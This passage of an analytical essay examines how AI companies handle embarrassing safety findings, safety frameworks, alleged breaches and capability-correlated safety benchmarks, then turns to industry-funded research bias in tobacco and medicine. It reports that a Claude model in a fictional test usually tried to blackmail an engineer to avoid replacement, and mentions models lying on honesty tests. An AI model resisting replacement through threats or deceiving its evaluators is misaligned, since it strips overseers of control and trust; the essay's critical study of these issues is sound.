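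No one has produced a suppressed paper, so the evidence here is much weaker than the evidence against Meta. OpenAI's published research doesn't settle the matter either. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save an average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. In 2026 it estimated that 18% of American jobs were at "relatively higher risk" in the near term, and Morningstar presented the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts. But that is tens of millions of jobs, and a team that wanted only good news could have left the number out. Judging whether the team is an advocacy arm would require knowing what it studied but didn't publish.

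### Damaging findings that companies publish

AI developers do publish some findings that embarrass them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when placed in a fictional office scenario, usually tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

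These disclosures are good evidence that some people inside the companies look for serious problems and can get them published. They are weaker evidence about what remains private, because a company can release several bad results and withhold the worst. Some disclosures are also less damaging to a company's reputation than others. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and a frightening result from an artificial test can support that image and make the model seem powerful. OpenAI's figure concerned real customers and was harder to present favorably, but OpenAI published it in a post about how much its newest model had improved, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

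A disclosure should carry more weight when it concerns a product already on sale, when no lawsuit or journalist was about to reveal the same information, and when the company also lists the tests it ran but did not report. Few disclosures include such a list, although neither of the other conditions would reveal selective publishing.

Even when a company approves a paper, the published version may leave out the implications of its findings. The Reuters investigation of Google describes a December 2020 paper showing that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Google allowed publication after the authors and its reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The authors cut a passage from a draft that explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

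## Safety commitments and safety benchmarks

The leading AI developers have policies, called safety frameworks, for deciding whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make weapons. A framework says which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies also publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Both can give a false impression of safety. A company can rewrite its framework before the rules restrict what it does, and a benchmark score can rise just because a model has become more capable.

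### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research group GovAI published in early 2026. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments such frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that the companies had fallen short.

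Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then rules. One danger, for example, is that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company would first describe the level of ability that worried it, then test the model and try hard to draw out everything it could do, because a half-hearted test could miss the danger. Someone had to judge whether the results crossed the threshold. If they did, the company had to add stricter safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. If it couldn't add them in time, it had to pause.

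These rules seem to have changed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic (2026) says they pushed it to build better filters for chemical and biological questions, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the company found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

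Anthropic says it added the safeguards as a precaution, but a less careful company could have looked at the same results and gone ahead without them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable. Still, the people who read the test results work for a company that would lose a great deal of money if they found a danger. They also need enough time and staff to look for one, which is why the disputed closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team mattered.

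### Alleged breaches

Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's public record of changes to safety policies and alleged violations of them. In the clearest case, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

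A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Critics of safety frameworks often ask for numerical limits, and xAI's limit made the first breach easy to see. But it also set exactly how much dishonesty xAI could allow in a model it released.

Whether OpenAI broke its safety commitment depends on how one reads the wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it made the safeguards depend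 on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for.

The case against Google rests partly on inference. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new risk evaluation after "a material increase in performance". Google first said that the existing evaluation applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and then said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google gave a misleading answer, but even if not, the score had more than doubled, which looks like a material increase.

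In Gallagher's view, companies consistently set aside safety commitments that conflict with a launch. The record of alleged breaches supports this for the launches it covers, but it can't show how often breaches occur, because nobody keeps a similar record of launches that a safety framework delayed, although the companies could supply one.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0, removing the language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It kept its existing safeguards. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would "strive to advance" these measures but did not promise to follow them on its own.

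Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so they did little to persuade other companies and governments of the danger. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. On this point, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

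Doubt about whether a model is dangerous is a poor reason to drop a pause. It could equally justify more caution, and Anthropic says it had treated doubt that way before. Karnofsky's point about pressure on the testers is better, but any burdensome rule creates such pressure, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the testing. The case therefore rests mostly on competition, which is a serious argument but could equally have been made in 2023.

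Anthropic had foreseen the problem. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, which was in a footnote, to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that people easily got the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

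Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

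Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. As they describe it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it openly. They think using the footnote would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding, and they prefer that it dropped the promise openly. But they also see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to give up revenue. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect.

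The new policy also raised one of the thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal case that it had controlled the risks. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer commits to making the formal case. The policy separates what Anthropic promises from what it recommends. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account.

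Version 3.0, the February policy, had removed references to cyber operations. Within months, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release because it was extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This suggests that the company's conduct depends on more than its written rules, which is reassuring about the executives now in charge. But those executives could change their minds, and a written commitment was supposed to keep the restraint in place if they did.

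### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally.

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for action against large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0 and an A is worth 4.0.

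| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Preparation for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

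The experts' main complaint was that the frameworks do too little to constrain the companies. Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release that the executives wanted.

The overall grade is less informative than the grades for separate areas. All six areas count equally, and one is information sharing, in which Anthropic earned a B+. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more about its models without making any of them safer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that bad practice is hard to distinguish from poor disclosure. The five companies that completed its survey took the top five places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions,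 but the other four may also have lost marks for not completing the survey.

### The November statement and the right to change a promise

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, because Anthropic announced the change, listed its reasons and published the new text. Google, by contrast, had removed its list of forbidden uses a year earlier without mentioning the removal in its announcement. Anthropic also keeps old versions of its policy online and provides marked-up copies showing the changes in later revisions, though it lists none for version 3.0, the largest revision.

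One reply is that a sensible company should update its promises. New evidence is a good reason to do so. If Anthropic learned that chatbots add nothing to the danger of nuclear weapons, continuing to test for that danger would be pointless. Version 3.0 of its policy removed nuclear and radiological risks, but without explanation. A change in competitors' behaviour is a weaker reason, because a promise to pause is mainly useful when competitors are not pausing. In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

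Anthropic can say that it never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and the footnote supports this. If so, it received credit for more than two years for a stronger promise than it had made, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct the impression. The charge of safety-washing therefore fits the old policy better than the new one, which is weaker but more candid. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar point more harshly, saying that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety".

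It is also hard to hold a company to a promise that changes often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before the February rewrite and four more between the rewrite and 8 July. Some of the later revisions may be small, but an employee who wants to object to a launch still has to check which version applies.

Legislation has not fixed this. California now requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met this requirement with a separate, much less detailed document, so the company is legally bound to the vaguer of its two policies.

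Some of these critics are connected to each other. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, the founder of the Midas Project, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies for the index. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also supplied some of the benchmarks behind the index. Treating the index, the Midas record and the statement as three independent criticisms of Anthropic therefore counts some of the same people more than once. Axios noted that several of the graders share significant concerns about advanced AI.

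Two of the index's indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its outlook. One is based on whether the company completed the institute's survey, and the other on whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These have little effect on the grades, since they are two of ten indicators in an area that makes up a sixth of the total. With equal weights, they would account for about 3% of a company's score. The graders also ranked Anthropic first, which would be unexpected if they were biased against it. The statement and the grade are compatible, because a C+ can be the highest grade given without being a good one.

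The facts in the Midas record come mostly from dated public documents, so a reader can check them without trusting the people who compiled them. Judgements that a framework deserves a B- and not a C, or that a company is "not safe", are harder to check and depend more on the graders' views.

### How a safety score can measure capability

Anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks and compare the results, which seems to avoid these arguments. But a score is useful evidence of safety work only if it measures something besides general ability. In *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with Scholl's essay, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks meet this condition.

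The researchers first gave each model a general capability score based on its results on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense. They rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others. The researchers then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

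In an invented example of the arithmetic, four models take two capability tests, one in mathematics and one in reading, and two safety tests, a truthfulness quiz and a test of whether they avoid flattering the user. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resists flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | -1.40 | 35 | 80 |
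| B | 40 | 40 | -1.21 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.76 | 45 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.84 | 70 | 40 |

When there are only two tests and their results rise together, the method weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Model A scored 1.34 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 0.63 below in reading, so its capability score is −1.97 ÷ 1.41, or −1.40.

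The next step is to rank the models from lowest to highest on each measure. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On truthfulness, B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. On flattery, A and D swap places, so Σd² is 18 and the correlation is −0.8.

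If a company replaces model A with model D, it can accurately announce that its model's truthfulness score has doubled, even though it may only have trained a bigger model. The company would probably say less about the flattery score, which has halved.

### What Ren and colleagues found

The results below are for chat models available in 2024. On every benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages and call anything under 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

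| What the benchmark is meant to test | Examples | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for research on supervising very capable AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Resistance to older kinds of misleading text | ANLI, AdvGLUE | 81.5%, 65.5% |
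| Social bias | BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | -37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Three types of attack | -42.8% to -28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful or flattering behaviour | MACHIAVELLI, Sycophancy | -49.9%, -66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | -87.5% to -81.1% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked models' general capability. This was true of tests of what a model knows about ethics but not of tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this distinction as a rule, because they also found that plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures are often wrong.

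The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on a common measure called the Brier score, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The second model's score is five times worse only because the model is less accurate. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

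Companies have used such scores in their publicity. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal prejudice and, for comparison, includes others whose answers are clear from the text. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues suggest other causes besides public relations. Researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety.

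The paper comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is one of its authors. Hendrycks helped create some of the benchmarks the paper judged favourably, such as WMDP, but he also helped create ETHICS, which it criticised, so self-interest does not explain the results well. The paper's conclusion that theoretical work on alignment is "counterproductive" goes further than the data, because a correlation can show that a benchmark measures an idea poorly but not that the idea is wrong.

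### When being more capable makes a model safer

One objection is that some capabilities make AI safer. A chatbot that knows more medicine will give patients fewer dangerous answers, whether the company calls the improvement safety or capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents.

They argue that if truthfulness improves whenever a company trains a larger model, a higher truthfulness score is no evidence that its safety researchers achieved anything, and those researchers might do better to work on problems that larger models won't solve. Larger models are also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, so giving a patient a safer answer does not make the model safer overall. A company can reasonably advertise a more accurate chatbot, but it is wrong to present that accuracy as proof that it has put safety ahead of speed.

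Another objection is that rich AI companies may build more capable models and also spend more on safety training, which would produce a correlation between safety scores and capability even if the safety benchmark were perfectly good. Ren and colleagues partly answer this. They also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, and TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, little of which safety training can explain.

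The paper acknowledges that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability. A strongly negative correlation lets companies present weak models as safe, because a model that knows no biology can score very well on WMDP.

### Later tests

Newer studies suggest the problem is more varied. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose dangerous actions when working as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. This supports the distinction between what models know and how they behave, and suggests that companies can't rely on smarter models being safer.

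In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of what agents did as safe or unsafe. Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored below 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, which is the score a program would get by always answering "unsafe". The correlation with capability, as measured by a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, was 0.71 for accuracy balanced across safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly.

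The second of those correlations had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. This is a reason to be cautious about all such studies, including Ren and colleagues' study, whose main results rest on 26 chat models, many from the same few companies.

Which models looked safe also depended on the benchmark. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, labelling only 4% of them correctly. It is a small model, so it may have avoided some of the harmful tasks because it could not finish them. Wang and colleagues do not think the differing results make any of the benchmarks invalid, since they test different things, but a customer can't use one score as a general measure of safety.

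The largest of the later studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because words like "bias" cover several separate problems. This lets a company choose a favorable benchmark, since a model that does badly on one benchmark for bias may do well on another. The study also confirmed the old suspicion about BBQ, whose accuracy score followed benchmarks for reasoning more closely than other benchmarks for bias. It found that this was often the only bias score in companies' recent announcements.

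### Who decides what outsiders test

Companies increasingly invite expert evaluators to test models before release, and these evaluators can look for dangers that a standard benchmark would miss. The 2026 index praised OpenAI for its range of outside testing. But the company usually decides which version of a model the evaluators receive, how long they have it, what they look for and what they may publish. An evaluator with two weeks to test a public chatbot might truthfully report that it gives little help with weapons. Readers could easily take this as a verdict on the company, even if the company was using a more capable model internally that the evaluator never saw.

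Some critics want evaluators to refuse work if they can't disclose the limits the company set on the evaluation, and to give companies no veto over what they publish. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses and the details of dangerous experiments, and an evaluator who refuses too often will learn nothing. But evaluators can say, without revealing either kind of secret, that they had two weeks and did not see the internal model.

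Anthropic's new policy shows how narrow the scope of outside review can be. It requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judges that it has "significantly redacted" the public version. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar, because the model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, elite research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. When it announced the policy, it said that none of its current models required such a review, although it was running trials. A separate annual check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe.

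Anthropic says its reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest, but it also appoints them. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute began asking companies whether their outside evaluators had financial ties to them, had a role in their governance or depended on their business. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer, or needs that developer's permission to see the next model, has a good reason to accept a narrow assignment without complaint.

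## How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

A company can change what a field believes without changing any researcher's opinions, by choosing whom to fund. The more common worry is that company money changes what researchers say. The best-known precedents for selective funding come from tobacco and medicine, and philosophers of science have built a mathematical model of how it can change a field's beliefs.

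### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1954, as evidence grew that cigarettes cause lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. John W. Hill, a public relations executive, had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*). A planning memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) advised putting the word "research" in the committee's name and appointing advisers "whose integrity is beyond question".

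The committee funded a great deal of real science. One of its announcements, *Tobacco Industry Group Gives Research Grants*, reported 378 grants to "independent scientists" at some 90 medical schools, laboratories and hospitals. According to *Big Tobacco and the human genome* (Wallace, 2009), the committee had awarded nearly $225 million to about 1,000 researchers by 1994, and genetics was central to its programme. The committee's first director, Clarence Cook Little, promoted the idea that a gene might both lead people to smoke and predispose them to cancer, in which case cigarettes would not be to blame. Geneticists did not have to believe this to be useful to the companies, because their work, which may have been excellent, drew attention to causes of cancer other than smoking. The committee rarely funded research that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer, according to Tobacco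 Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

British American Tobacco ran a similar programme. Between 1990 and 1995 it put 52% of a £2.6 million research budget into genetics. Its contracts let researchers publish what they liked as long as they sent the company a copy at least 28 days beforehand. The company could allow this freedom because it had chosen the projects partly for how well they served its strategy. The largest project was at a unit led by Jeffrey Idle. In 1984, four years before the company agreed to fund the work, Idle had published a paper linking a gene with the risk of lung cancer. While receiving the company's money, he founded a journal, which published 14 of the 25 tobacco-funded papers that Wallace traced to the team.

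Tobacco is a poor test of whether choosing the right scientists is enough to bias a field, though, because the industry also did much worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) revealed that in the 1970s and 1980s the industry's lawyers made "special project" grants, which bypassed the council's scientific advisers and went to scientists whose work might help the companies in court. The companies also hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, and a 1998 legal settlement required the council to dissolve.

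### The funding effect in medicine

The funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, has been better measured in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 sponsored studies in 100 would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

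Careless work does not seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug). Some of the gap may come from choices that these checks miss. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists several, such as comparing a drug with an inappropriate dose of its rival or not publishing bad results. Some of the gap may also be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. But it is harder to excuse the finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

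*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides newer evidence from 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Both groups had industry funding, so the comparison can't show how either differs from fully independent trials.

### The heart drugs

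*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a medical disaster and argues that researchers had conflicts of interest, but that these were not the main cause. Doctors believed that irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, and some hoped that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs "may sometimes aggravate arrhythmia and thus threaten survival". Lown's group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether the patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged it by whether the arrhythmia subsided. Their method took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

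Drug companies chose academic partners who used the quick method. When the companies held a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it, and speakers argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Morganroth had held the same views before working with industry. But company money helped researchers with those views publish many papers, and they later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. During the 1980s the quick method became the default, even among researchers without company funding.

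A large trial then counted deaths among patients randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. It randomized only patients whose arrhythmia a drug had already suppressed, so all of them were successes by the quick method. For two of the drugs, the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a death rate of 7.7% after an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% for patients on a placebo. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that the companies' data on these two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and had given no indication of the danger. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

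Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which is good evidence that they were sincere. But when Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. This evidently didn't sway Winkle, but colleagues who saw it may have become more careful about which questions they asked.

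### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner simulated researchers who care only about the truth and whose beliefs are not influenced by money, and showed that their field can still go wrong. In what they call industrial selection, industry biases the field by funding researchers whose existing methods suit it, without changing anyone's views.

They adapted an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers choose between action A, giving no drug, and action B, giving the drug. A succeeds with probability pA = 0.5 and B with probability pB = 0.45, so patients do slightly worse on the drug, but nobody knows this at the start. Each round has three steps:

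1. Each researcher takes whichever action they think is better and tries it on a number of patients, initially somewhere between 50 and 100 depending on the researcher.
2. Researchers share their results with the colleagues in their network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
3. With probability 0.02, one researcher leaves at random and a newcomer arrives.

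The researchers also differ in method. Two of them may give the same drug, but one counts a steadier heartbeat as a success and the other counts survival. Holman and Bruner represent this by giving each researcher one success rate for A (no drug) and another for B (the drug), drawn from normal distributions centred on 0.5 and 0.45 with standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, everyone's method favours A. If σ is 0.05, about 24% of researchers have methods that make the drug look better than no drug, and running more trials with those methods only makes them more confident of the wrong answer.

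A newcomer starts with random beliefs and a random output, but learns a method from somebody already in the field. The chance of copying researcher k is k's output divided by the total output of all the researchers the newcomer could copy (Eₖ ÷ ΣEₙ). More productive researchers therefore pass their methods to more newcomers.

The company's only rule is to add F trials a round to the output of anyone whose personal success rate for the drug is above pB + T, and it asks for nothing in return. With T = 0.03, it funds everyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 0.48.

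Holman and Bruner ran the simulation with company money adding 0, 20 or 100 trials a round for the favoured researchers. Even without the money, the community was less likely to settle on the right answer when its methods varied more. Adding 20 trials made the right answer less likely, and adding 100 made it less likely still. The money had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select. The general pattern held in both dense and sparse networks.

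The copying rule explains much of this. Suppose a researcher has just left and 5 of the remaining 19 use methods that the company likes. Five is a typical number if σ is 0.05, because about 27% of researchers then pass the threshold. Suppose also that each researcher runs 75 trials a round, which is the average. The five produce 375 of the 1,425 trials, so a newcomer has a 26% chance of copying one of them. If the company gives each of the five another 100 trials, they produce 875 of 1,925, and the chance rises to 45%.

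A newcomer who copies a favoured method also qualifies for the money, so the advantage grows. If an unfunded researcher leaves next, the remaining 19 researchers will include six favoured ones, who will produce 1,050 of the 2,025 trials, and the next newcomer will have a 52% chance of copying one of them. The last column of the table shows what happens if this continues until only one kind of method is left, starting with five favoured researchers out of 20. That column is calculated from the copying rule, with the same base of 75 trials for everyone, and is not one of Holman and Bruner's results.

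| Trials added for each favoured researcher (F) | Chance that the next newcomer copies a favoured method | Chance that favoured methods eventually take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 20 | 31% | 68% |
| 100 | 45% | 98% |

A modest grant can therefore matter a lot if it lasts. But a takeover would take thousands of rounds, because someone leaves only once every 50 rounds on average. The money also has an immediate effect, because funded researchers supply more of the evidence their colleagues see.

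*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how a company could increase the effect by publicising the favourable results its chosen researchers produce. It also points out that nobody needs to use a bad method. A geneticist's work on inherited cancer can be flawless and still benefit tobacco companies if there is more research of that kind than research on cigarettes.

### Why public grants can make the bias worse

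Public money does not always correct this bias. Holman and Bruner extended the model with a public agency that gives extra trials to any researcher whose output is above 75 trials a round. This made the community less accurate when the agency counted all of a researcher's output, including the trials the company had paid for.

In this example, base output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, and a public grant requires 75, so half of the researchers without company money qualify. A researcher with 20 extra trials from the company needs a base of only 55, and 90% of them have that. The agency is trying to reward merit, but it ends up favoring researchers the company already funds.

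The bias shrinks if the agency ignores company-funded trials when it judges output. Half of each group then qualifies, and in the simulations public grants made the community significantly more accurate. But the rule would be hard to apply. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the agency would have to know which work companies had paid for, and that researchers' disclosures are unreliable. A company may also provide a dataset or computing power that helps with everything a researcher does, and nobody could then say exactly which papers to exclude.

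Some evidence suggests that real careers work as the model assumes. Holman, in *What, Me Worry?* (2021), reviews studies showing that academics who work with companies tend to publish more, and that moderate involvement improves both their reputation and their chances of a public grant. The model leaves out the limits of this advantage. One study found that productivity fell once company work made up more than 30 to 40% of a researcher's projects, and another found that colleagues thought less of researchers heavily involved with industry. Specialists in research policy usually count the extra publications as a benefit. Holman replies that counting publications cannot show whether company money has distorted their content.

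*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) says that public funders of computer science commonly favour applicants who already have funding from, or collaborations with, companies such as Google or Microsoft. It proposes that funders choose the projects first and find industrial partners for them afterwards. Companies' earlier choices would then no longer determine who gets public grants, although researchers who had published more with company help would still have an advantage.

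The case of the heart drugs suggests another use for public money. Many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, but those grants did not prevent the disaster. A government-supported trial exposed it by studying the expensive question the companies had avoided.

### A company that has to learn whom to fund

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think the 2017 model makes the company's task too easy by assuming it knows every researcher's success rate in advance. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge and works out whom to fund through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn rewards.

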